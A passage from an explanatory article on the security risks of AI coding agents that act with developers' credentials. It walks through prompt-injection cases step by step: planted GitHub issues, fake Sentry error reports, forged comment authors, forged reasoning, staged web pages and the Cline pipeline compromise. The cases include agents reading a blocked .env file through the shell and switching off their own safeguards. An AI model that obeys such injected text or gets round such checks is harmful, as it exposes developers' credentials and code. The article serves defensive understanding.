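# Security risks of AI coding agents that hold user credentials and configuration access

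## What a coding agent can reach and whose authority it uses

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and calling services in a loop until it finishes a task that a developer described in a sentence or two. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These agents can also push code to shared repositories, publish packages and operate cloud accounts. To do this, they need credentials that prove identity to a service, such as tokens, API keys, SSH keys or logged-in sessions. They usually use the developer's own credentials.

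The security problem is that the agent acts with the developer's authority, but other people write much of the text that steers it, including bug reports, documentation, comments in downloaded code, and settings files in cloned projects. Someone who puts the right instructions where the model will read them may be able to use that authority without guessing a password or finding a conventional software bug.

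### One request, step by step

A user might ask a coding agent to "fix this issue and open a pull request". An issue is a bug report or feature request on a code-hosting site such as GitHub, and a pull request is a proposed change that the repository's owners can accept or reject.

The model only takes in and produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, builds the model's input, runs commands and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, which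 ends the turn.

Codex places the developer's request in the prompt after the vendor's base instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach), standing instructions from several files, and the current directory. Each file, test log and web page that the agent then reads is added as tool output, so by the end the developer may have written only a dozen of the tens of thousands of words in the prompt.

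The table shows how the request moves through a typical session. An MCP server in the table is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

| Step | Text that enters the prompt | Authority behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| The harness queries the model | Standing instructions, tool definitions, the request | API key or login for the model provider |
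| The agent fetches the issue, often through an MCP server | Title, description and comments, possibly from strangers | GitHub token |
| The agent searches the project | Source code, comments, README files | The developer's account on the operating system |
| The agent installs dependencies and runs tests | Installer output, error messages | Package-registry token for private packages; any database password or cloud key that the tests use |
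| The agent pushes a branch | Output of the git program | SSH key or GitHub token |
| The agent opens the pull request | The service's reply | GitHub token |

The third row is easy to overlook because it involves no token. The harness runs under the developer's user account, so the operating system lets it open whatever the developer can open. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states the general rule: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

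Permission settings narrow the agent's reach somewhat. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for the developer's approval before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions instead of the developer and blocks those it rates as risky. The harness can also undo file edits from snapshots, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for databases, deployments or other remote systems. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. According to Bolin, tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, so if the agent fetches the issue and opens the pull request through an MCP server, it uses the GitHub token outside the sandbox for those two steps.

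### Where the credentials sit

On a developer's machine, credentials tend to collect in a few places:

- Environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Claude Code can take its own API key this way.
- Files. SSH private keys and package-registry tokens usually live in the home directory, and many projects keep cloud keys in a file named `.env` beside the code.
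- Command-line logins, such as a cloud provider's saved profile. Codex's login is one of these: OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives its location as either a file in the user's Codex folder or the operating system's keychain.
- MCP settings, which may hold the token that an MCP server uses to reach GitHub, an issue tracker or a database.

MCP configuration files are the newest of these places, and developers seem to handle them carelessly. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol for granting limited access without handing over a permanent secret. It also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. Both sets of figures are taken from Ganesan's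 paper rather than the original studies, and the survey counts only secrets that people published by mistake, so it doesn't measure how many more are in private files.

A command that the agent runs can reach most of these places because a new program normally receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that launched it and runs under the same user account. Developers depend on this. A test runner, for example, may use the variables to find the compiler and the right database. But the copying continues down the whole chain. When the developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a package installer, the variables also reach the scripts that the installer runs, including one from a package whose author the developer has never heard of.

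According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, variables that a user puts in a Claude Code settings file go into the process environment, and subprocesses inherit them. For cloud sessions, Anthropic warns that any command can read the configured values and that no dedicated secrets store exists, so users should not add API keys. Codex has a setting that controls which variables a subprocess receives. It can start from an empty list, and it includes a filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. That filter would miss a database address with a password inside it if the variable had a name like DATABASE_URL, which contains none of those words.

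Filtering environment variables also doesn't protect credentials stored in files. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with planted instructions, one of which was to find local cloud credentials. The agent started scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because this was slow. The attacker did not need to know where the keys were, so keeping a key file in an unusual location is weak protection against an agent that can run a search and read the results.

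Credentials can also spread as a side effect of normal work. Claude Code saves every message and tool result of a session in a plaintext file in the home directory. If a test prints a password in an error message, Claude Code sends the password to the model provider with the next query and keeps it in the session file.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Computer security had a term for this arrangement long before language models. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a program opening a file on Unix gives the file's name but presents no credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on which user the program runs as. The paper compares this to a building with no keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone recognised as worthy.

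Most of a coding agent's actions use credentials that the model never has to see. When the agent pushes a branch, for example, the model writes a git command with no token in it, and git finds the SSH key or saved login by itself. This is convenient, but the command doesn't record which authority the developer meant to grant for the task.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example of what can go wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on language use in (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One user, who had no right to write to (SYSX)BILL,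 named it as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct and became dangerous only when somebody added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which to use for which file. Checking the file name did not fix the problem, because users had legitimate reasons to write into other directories and BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. Tymshare then added a way for programs to switch explicitly between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user without permission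 to write to the billing file would have had no such object to give to the compiler.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing it. A coding agent on a developer's machine is like the compiler, with the developer's credentials in place of the home-directory licence. Someone who writes an issue can include a sentence that tricks the agent into misusing those credentials on a private repository or a production database, just as the user typed a file name that tricked the compiler into misusing its licence on the billing file.

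An agent differs from Tymshare's compiler in ways that generally leave it worse off. The compiler accepted a name from outside in one known place, whereas an agent can pick up a harmful instruction from anything it reads. The Tymshare user was also a customer with some authority of their own, while a stranger who files an issue may have no rights on the developer's machine. The most important difference is who chooses which authority to use. Switching between authorities could work for the compiler because a programmer knew in advance which output was statistics and which was debugging. In an agent, the model would choose immediately after reading the attacker's text. So making the agent select a credential for each action helps only if something other than the model checks the choice.

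### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It works because the developer's request and the untrusted text reach the model as one sequence of tokens (small units of text), and nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat them differently.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

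Harnesses label the text they give the model. Codex, for example, gives items in its prompt a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, then assistant. These labels matter, and training can make a model respect them more often, but they are still part of the input that the model interprets. File permissions, by contrast, are enforced by the operating system. Liu and colleagues similarly call the root cause architectural, because current assistants have no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

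Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when an injected instruction can lead to data theft. The three conditions are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent meets all three, an attacker can make it fetch private data and send it out. The data can leave through something as ordinary as a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link that the user clicks. His example from software development is GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three conditions in one tool because it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests.

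The ordinary request from the start of this section meets all three conditions even without an attacker. The agent can reach private code and credentials, has to read the issue, and has to publish a pull request. Willison usually recommends cutting the outgoing channel as the easiest of the three to remove, but that is awkward here because the pull request the developer asked for is the outgoing channel. Removing the private data is often more practical, for instance by running the agent on a machine that holds one public repository and little else.

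The trifecta only covers data theft, so an agent without it isn't necessarily safe. An agent that reads text written by strangers and can write to a repository could add a back door or delete a branch even if it can't read any secrets.

### Who might attack

Ganesan organizes his threat model by each attacker's starting position, which is useful because attackers need more luck from some positions than from others.

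An attacker who controls text that the agent reads does not need access to the machine. Opening an issue, editing a documentation page, or writing the README of a package that the project uses may be enough. But the attacker can influence the agent only through that text, so the attack fails whenever the model ignores it or the harness blocks the resulting action.

Code that runs on the same machine can access credentials without going through the model. The install script of a compromised package, for example, runs under the developer's account and can read key files and environment variables directly. The agent may only have run the installer, perhaps with nobody watching. Ganesan points out that an agent's own safeguards do not observe what its subprocesses do, so the harness may approve "install the dependencies" without detecting what the install script then does.

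When the agent contacts a website or remote MCP server, the server's operator receives whatever the agent sends and can try any token in it on other services. The text the server returns also goes into the prompt. An MCP server can add text even before the agent calls a tool, because its tool descriptions go into the prompt first. Bolin notes that an MCP server can also change its list of tools during a session.

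Real attacks can combine these positions. For example, a malicious package can carry both instructions in its README and a script that runs on installation. For agents in the cloud, Ganesan adds an attacker who has tampered with the software image that the session starts from.

### Stealing a credential and using it in place

An attacker in any of these positions can try either to steal a copy of the credential or to have the agent use it where it is.

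In November 2025, Willison described an example of credential theft. PromptArmor, a security firm, targeted Antigravity, Google's coding environment, with a web page that posed as a guide to connecting two systems. Instructions in type one pixel high directed the agent to collect the cloud keys from the project's `.env` file and visit a web address that contained them. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file because the project's ignore list covered it, so the agent read it with a shell command instead. The browser tool had a list of permitted sites, but the default list included a service on which anyone can record incoming requests. Keys like these are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them. The attacker can therefore use them without the agent, from any machine, until they expire or somebody revokes them.

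According to Ganesan, in the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The token never had to leave the developer's machine, and GitHub received only requests that the token permitted. Ganesan traces the leak to one broad token that covered every repository the user could reach.

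Several defences stop an attacker from stealing a credential but not from misusing it through the agent. If a key sits in secure hardware that never releases it, nobody can copy it, but a hijacked agent can still request signatures with it. Keeping tokens out of the prompt has the same limit. A stricter list of allowed network addresses would have interfered with the Antigravity theft, but not with a leak that went through GitHub itself. A stolen token may be detected when someone logs in with it from an unfamiliar machine, whereas misuse through the agent comes from the developer's own machine under the developer's own name. Ganesan's proposed system, which is not yet fully built, relies on hardware-bound keys, and he concedes that an attacker who controls the text could still misuse any service the agent has permission to use.

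Suppose a developer works with 40 repositories, 30 private and 10 public, and has one token that can read and write all of them for 90 days. The agent needs an hour to fix an issue in one public repository. The task requires no access to private repositories, but the token exposes all 30. The task also requires write access to only one repository, so 39 of the token's 40 write permissions (97.5%) are unnecessary for the task but available to an attacker who gains use of the token.

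Multiplying repositories by hours of access adds time to the count. A thief who copies the token at the start has up to 40 × 2,160 = 86,400 repository-hours, while an attacker who can only steer the agent during its one-hour session has 40. Restricting the token to one repository helps against both attacks, reducing the figures to 2,160 and 1. Keeping all 40 repositories but cutting the token's life to an hour helps mainly against theft, because it reduces the thief's figure to 40 but leaves the other attacker's at 40.

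Repository-hours are a crude unit. A thief could probably copy 30 repositories within minutes, so even the one-hour token allows most of the confidentiality loss. Repositories also differ in value, and one containing a forgotten cloud key could matter more than the other 39 together. Even in the best case in this count, a token for one repository and one hour, a hijacked agent can put a bad change into the code that the developer asked it to fix.

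## Instructions hidden in text the agent reads while working

An attacker who controls only text must get the model to act on it, which depends on how the model distinguishes the developer's words from a stranger's.

### How a model works out who is speaking

The role labels described earlier are tags around each part of the prompt. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey text tagged as the user's and to treat tool output as information only. But a tag is only a few tokens in a very long sequence. User messages also tend to read like requests, and a model's reasoning has a recognisable style, so a model can learn to infer the role from how the text is written and pay little attention to the tag.

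Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role tags determine how models represent the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. They then put tool tags around text that users had written in 200 real conversations and ran the probe on it. Across four models, the probe gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user. If the tags governed how models represent text, the probe should have rated it as tool output.

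Ye and colleagues also built an attack on this weakness. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and generally act on what those steps conclude. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and added it to the request. They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of things a model should refuse. The forgery raised compliance from at most 4% to more than 80% for three of the models and to 17–52% for the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when a model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the target's characteristic phrasing, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

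The drop from 61% to 10% comes from chat requests for forbidden material, with no agent or credential involved, so it can't be used to estimate how many hijackings rewording would prevent. It is better evidence about the mechanism, because the style of the requests changed while their argument stayed roughly the same.

Two other experiments in the paper are closer to a coding agent's situation. In one, an agent with shell access and a `.env` file had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. A fake user command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%. The other experiment placed the same upload command in 212 different templates, some of which simply labelled the next lines as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the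 time in the group the probe rated least like user text and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly because they have memorised what past attacks looked like, and that they don't reliably identify where text came from. The experiments support this for the models tested, but the probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks targeted models from 2025. The link between the probe's rating and attack success could also be partly due to some templates being persuasive for another reason, although it held when the researchers controlled for the role that a template declared. Most of these models ignored a plain injected command, which succeeded only 0–2% of the time, but failed when the attacker added a paragraph in the right style.

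### A public issue and a private repository

The 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server is probably the simplest example of this with a real developer tool. Invariant Labs, a security company, disclosed it, and Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the starting point as an assistant such as Claude Desktop with access to the developer's GitHub account. Together with Ganesan's account, the steps are:

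1. The developer connects the agent to GitHub's MCP server with a token that covers public and private repositories.
2. The attacker opens an issue in one of the public repositories and writes instructions for the agent in it.
3. The developer asks the agent to look through the open issues.
4. The agent fetches the issue, which puts the attacker's instructions in the prompt as tool output.
5. The agent follows them and reads private repositories with the same token.
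6. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository that contains what it read. The attacker only has to visit the page.

A person could have stopped the attack at step 5. According to Securing Intelligence, the MCP specification recommends that a human confirm every tool call, but many users choose "always allow" for convenience. Step 6 is harder to catch because a developer who asks an agent to deal with issues expects a pull request at the end. Reading a private repository to answer a public issue is unusual, but it happens in the middle of a long series of routine reads.

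The agent used the developer's GitHub token without moving it elsewhere. Invariant disclosed the attack as an exploitable weakness and did not report an actual theft.

A similar problem turned up a year later in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack in which someone hides a comment containing instructions in a pull request. When a reviewer asks an agent to examine the request, the agent uses the reviewer's access to read sensitive data from a wiki in another project, then posts it where the attacker can see it. This can work because the formatted page the reviewer sees doesn't display the comment, but the agent receives the underlying text.

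The attack uses the reviewer's permissions, which are often broader than those of the person who submitted the change. It could therefore be useful to a contractor or junior employee with access to one project, as well as to a complete outsider. Underhill describes the attack as possible but does not link it to a known victim.

### Planted error reports

Most developers know that strangers can write issues and comments. They may be less suspicious of an error log, which looks like something a machine produced.

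Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications. When a web page crashes, the report comes from the visitor's browser, so the page has to include a key, called a DSN, that lets any browser submit reports but not read them. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish. That was reasonable when only people read the reports, because a stranger with the key could do little more than fill the log with junk. The risk grew when developers gave the log to agents that can run commands, much as Tymshare's compiler became dangerous when staff gave it a licence.

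Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) demonstrates an attack through Sentry, an error-tracking service. The attacker copies the Sentry DSN from a website's source code and uses it to submit a made-up error. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the attacker formats the message so that, when Sentry's MCP server returns it, it looks just like Sentry's own template. The report includes a "Resolution" section with a command. When the developer asks the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent treats the section as official advice and runs the command, which downloads and starts the attacker's package under the developer's account.

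The attacker can then take copies of credentials, which the GitHub attack did not require. Tenet lists cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Sentry tokens in environment variables, along with saved git logins and the addresses of private repositories.

Tenet's results include three figures that measure different things:

- An 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes this to controlled tests. Neither it nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of attempts, so 85% could rest on a handful of attempts or on hundreds.
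- More than 100 successes. Tenet calls this controlled testing but also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and Infosecurity Magazine refers to "real-world targets". It seems that agents at real organisations ran Tenet's code.
- 2,388 organisations with a valid DSN that accepts planted reports. This doesn't show how many of them have an agent connected to Sentry, or how many let it run commands without review.

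The company also has a commercial interest in the findings. It specialises in securing AI agents, and in its post it invites readers to book a demo and argues that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. This doesn't invalidate the demonstration, since the steps are specific enough for others to check and Sentry acknowledged the problem. But the claim that nothing else can catch the attack is more doubtful. For example, a sandbox that withheld credentials from the downloaded package would limit the damage even if the agent ran it.

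According to The Next Web, Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. Sentry declined to fix the root of the problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string in the payload. Its position has some merit, because an error message can legitimately contain almost any text, and a service that accepts reports from every visitor's browser has no obvious way to distinguish a real crash from an invented one. But the filter does little, because an attacker can reword the request.

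The Next Web also reports that agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, probably because the planted text looked like Sentry's own guidance and the agents did not treat it as untrusted. An outside research team planted the code that agents at real organisations apparently ran. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Next Web reports criminal use of the method.

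### Forging who wrote a comment

A developer could give the agent a more specific instruction, such as to apply a fix from an issue only if one of the project's maintainers suggested it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can defeat this instruction without asking the agent to disobey it, even though GitHub supplies the author and role of every comment and the commenter can't change either.

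The tool that fetches a GitHub issue often returns it in JSON, a text format that uses braces and quotation marks to separate fields. Each comment has an author field, which GitHub fills in, and a body field, which the commenter fills in. The attacker writes a body with text that looks like the end of one comment and the start of another, with a maintainer listed as the second comment's author. The fake comment recommends a command that appears to solve the problem. When the user asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent mistakes the fake comment for a real one and runs the attacker's command.

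In conventional software, escaping is a good defence against this. The tool puts a backslash in front of each quotation mark inside the body, so that a parser reads it as an ordinary character and not as the end of the field. But a language model predicts text from patterns instead of parsing JSON by fixed rules, and an escaped quotation mark looks enough like a real one that the model often treats it as a boundary. An attack can therefore work even when the escaping is correct.

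Choi and colleagues use a formula to describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection. In it, I stands for the instructions, T for the trusted data (such as author names), U for the untrusted data (such as comment bodies), and A for the text the attacker adds to U. The symbol ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
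- Agent data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In the second case, I doesn't change, and the agent is still doing what the developer asked. So a defence that scans for foreign commands, or checks whether the agent has drifted from its task, may detect nothing.

The researchers got this to work on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. By default, all three ask for approval before running a shell command. They also show the reasoning behind the request, which here repeats the false claim that a maintainer recommended the command. Someone who reads the request carefully could still approve the command unless they open the issue on GitHub and check who wrote the comment.

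A second version targets code review. The attacker submits a pull request with malicious code and writes a description that imitates the harness's record of a tool call. The fake record shows that the agent has already fetched the code changes and that they are harmless. The agent reviews the fake changes instead of fetching the real ones, then merges the pull request. This attack relies on the developer's merge rights, which the GitHub token usually grants. In the forged-comment attack, the command runs on the developer's machine and can access anything the developer's account can.

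Across six models, the underlying trick succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of tests with JSON and 33.3–100% with web-page data. More worryingly, data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time against state-of-the-art agent defences, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary instruction injection. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly on a test of instruction injection and still be easy to mislead about who wrote what.

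These were proofs of concept, with no known victims. The researchers reported them to the vendors before submitting the paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. The attacks depend on the attacker knowing the format in which the agent receives data. For GitHub issues this isn't much of an obstacle, because the tools the agents use to fetch them are open source.

### Web pages

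Coding agents also look up documentation and error messages on the web, where an attacker can control a whole page. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Antigravity attack described earlier used a browser subagent, which operates a browser for the main agent, to send the credentials out.

Choi and colleagues found that an attacker may need to control only one product review on an otherwise legitimate page. Web agents commonly receive a simplified version of a page in which each button has a number. The attacker writes a review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When an agent tries to click "Read More" to see the rest of the review, it clicks "Buy Now" instead and makes a purchase. The attack uses the shopper's logged-in session, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. It worked on Antigravity, Claude in Chrome and Nanobrowser,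 but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that the attacker can't guess. This was a demonstration, with no known victims.

Several coding tools now have a built-in browser, which can put a hostile page close to the developer's files and logins. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reported in November that security researchers had found a class of flaws affecting five tools (Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop). A malicious page could exploit them to steal credentials, read local files and even cause an agent to turn off its own safeguards. Turning off the safeguards could be the most serious effect, because the agent's later actions would face fewer checks. The findings show that the problem is not limited to one vendor, but not how often an attack succeeds. Smith's summary mentions no victims.

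All of these attacks show the agent something false straight away. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a slower approach in *The Long Con on the Web*. Their attack site appears to be a guide to the agent's task and offers five steps of correct help, each with a result the agent can check. The last page then adds a harmful action as if it were one more step.

In one scenario, an agent reads a guide to processing a travel reimbursement. After five useful steps, the guide includes an instruction to send a confirmation letter to an outside travel company in the finance department's name, supposedly before a 16:00 deadline. The agent can send the letter, and the request fits the task. But the reimbursement would go through the next day without the letter, and the agent can't check the deadline.

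The researchers built 56 simulated company environments by combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm, including data theft, running untrusted code and irreversible deletion. They counted an attack as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change, not if the agent merely said it had complied. The agent could finish every task safely.

| Agent and model | Environments where the attack succeeded | Success rate |
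|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48 of 56 | 85.7% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 of 56 | 67.9% |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | 34 of 56 | 60.7% |

The average success rate is 71.4%, but each environment allowed up to two tries, and one success was enough. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 47%. This estimate is rough because the real chance surely varied between environments, but an attacker who gets only one visit from an agent should expect a rate below 71.4%.

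Xu and colleagues also assume an unusually well-prepared attacker, who knows the company's workflow, what the agent will search for and which optional feature to misuse, and who can make the site appear in the agent's search results. Building up trust helped in their tests, where the method beat four existing injection attacks, but it may not be necessary. They cite *Mind the Web*, which reports success rates above 80% on five web agents from a single page with instructions suited to the task. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their percentages don't show which method is stronger.

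In these scenarios, the attacker exploits business access the agent already has, such as permission to send a letter for the finance department or delete stored files. The companies were fictional and all traffic stayed on a local network, so there were no real victims. Xu and colleagues also tested a check of where a sensitive action came from, whether the task needs it and whether anyone authorised it. In their tests, this cut the attack's success rate to zero and the agents still completed every task, although the same team designed both the attack and the defence.

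## Agents that run automatically in build pipelines

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to wait for a developer to start the agent and ask it to read the planted text. Many projects also run coding agents in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, build and release software when something changes in a repository. An agent in a pipeline might label each new issue or review each pull request without anyone asking it to.

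On GitHub, these jobs run through a service called GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the repository lists the steps of a job and the event that starts it. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and gives the job a token for the repository. The workflow can also give the job some of the project's secrets, which are passwords and keys that the maintainers store with GitHub.

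If opening an issue starts the agent, anyone with a GitHub account can start it as often as they like. Nobody is there to approve commands, so the workflow has to allow some of them in advance. The credentials belong to the project rather than to one developer, so someone who steals a publishing token can send malicious code to everyone who installs the software.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub for workflows that use the vendors' packaged agents. The search found roughly 30,300 files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts measure adoption better than exposure, because the search doesn't show how many of the workflows let a stranger start the agent.

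### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. The agent could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

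1. The attacker opens an issue whose title poses as an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package, and its install script runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. The attacker's code replaces files in the repository's build cache.
4. The nightly release job restores those files at about 2 AM UTC and runs the attacker's code.
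5. The code copies the tokens that the job uses to publish Cline.

The issue-answering job looked fairly safe on its own, but the cache connected it to a job with much more authority. The issue-answering job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code, and the only secret the job could reach directly was an Anthropic API key.

A build cache stores downloaded dependencies so that later jobs don't have to fetch them. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can write to the cache that the branch's other jobs read, even if the workflow never uses caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, and Cline's issue-answering job had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025, GitHub began evicting the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB, rather than once every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore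 fill the cache with junk data to force out the legitimate entries and save new entries under the same names within minutes.

Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, not a single extension. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

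Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the planted package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. For the cache, he relies on a tool he had already released and used in several other disclosures.

### The disclosure and the unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately. Three more attempts to reach the company, the last on 7 February, also fail |
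| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | Someone emails Khan anonymously and claims to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwards the claim to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
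| 17 February, 3:26 AM Pacific | Someone uses a Cline npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
| 17 February, 11:23 AM Pacific | Cline publishes a clean version, then marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that staff checked the deletion on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but this page didn't list the exposed token. Cline had also received a specific warning in the anonymous email a week before the release.

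The unauthorised version was online for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Download counts include automated builds and repeat installs, so the number of affected developers was probably lower. Cline's editor extension, which has millions of installs, was unaffected.

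The only change to the program was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to the developer's machine. Rizwan calls the payload benign, and the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives it a low severity rating. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same release as malicious code. The low rating fits what the release did to its users but doesn't reflect the publisher's ability to run any code on those machines under the developers' own accounts.

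### How firmly the evidence ties the release to the injection

The publisher used a token that the flawed workflow had exposed, but no first-hand account establishes that an issue title led to its theft.

Khan writes that the actor "presumably" exploited the same flaw. He found that the failed jobs between 31 January and 3 February showed a sign typical of his own cache tool, which anyone can download. This is fairly good evidence that someone tampered with the cache before he published anything. Aikido Security had described the same kind of misconfiguration in December 2025, so others knew what to look for. But Khan couldn't determine how the person who tampered with the cache first got into the pipeline, and he calls the issue workflow only "the most obvious path".

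Rizwan explains the flaw in detail and confirms that a third party used the exposed token. He describes how an attacker could get from an issue to the token, but not how this attacker did. The only explanation in the advisory is a "compromised npm publish token", with no mention of an agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the actor "exploited the same flaw", a firmer claim than either Khan's or Cline's account supports.

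The injection is still the most likely explanation. The cache tampering came first, the nightly job held the npm token, and someone claimed to have working credentials the day after the disclosure. But none of these accounts identifies the issue that would have started the attack, and tokens can leak in other ways.

Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases directly from an identified workflow. Rizwan concludes that giving an agent shell access while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

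### Comment and Control

In April 2026, two months after the Cline release, the researcher Aonan Guan published a method he named Comment and Control. He showed that similar attacks worked on agents from three vendors. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the stolen credentials, because the agent publishes them on GitHub.

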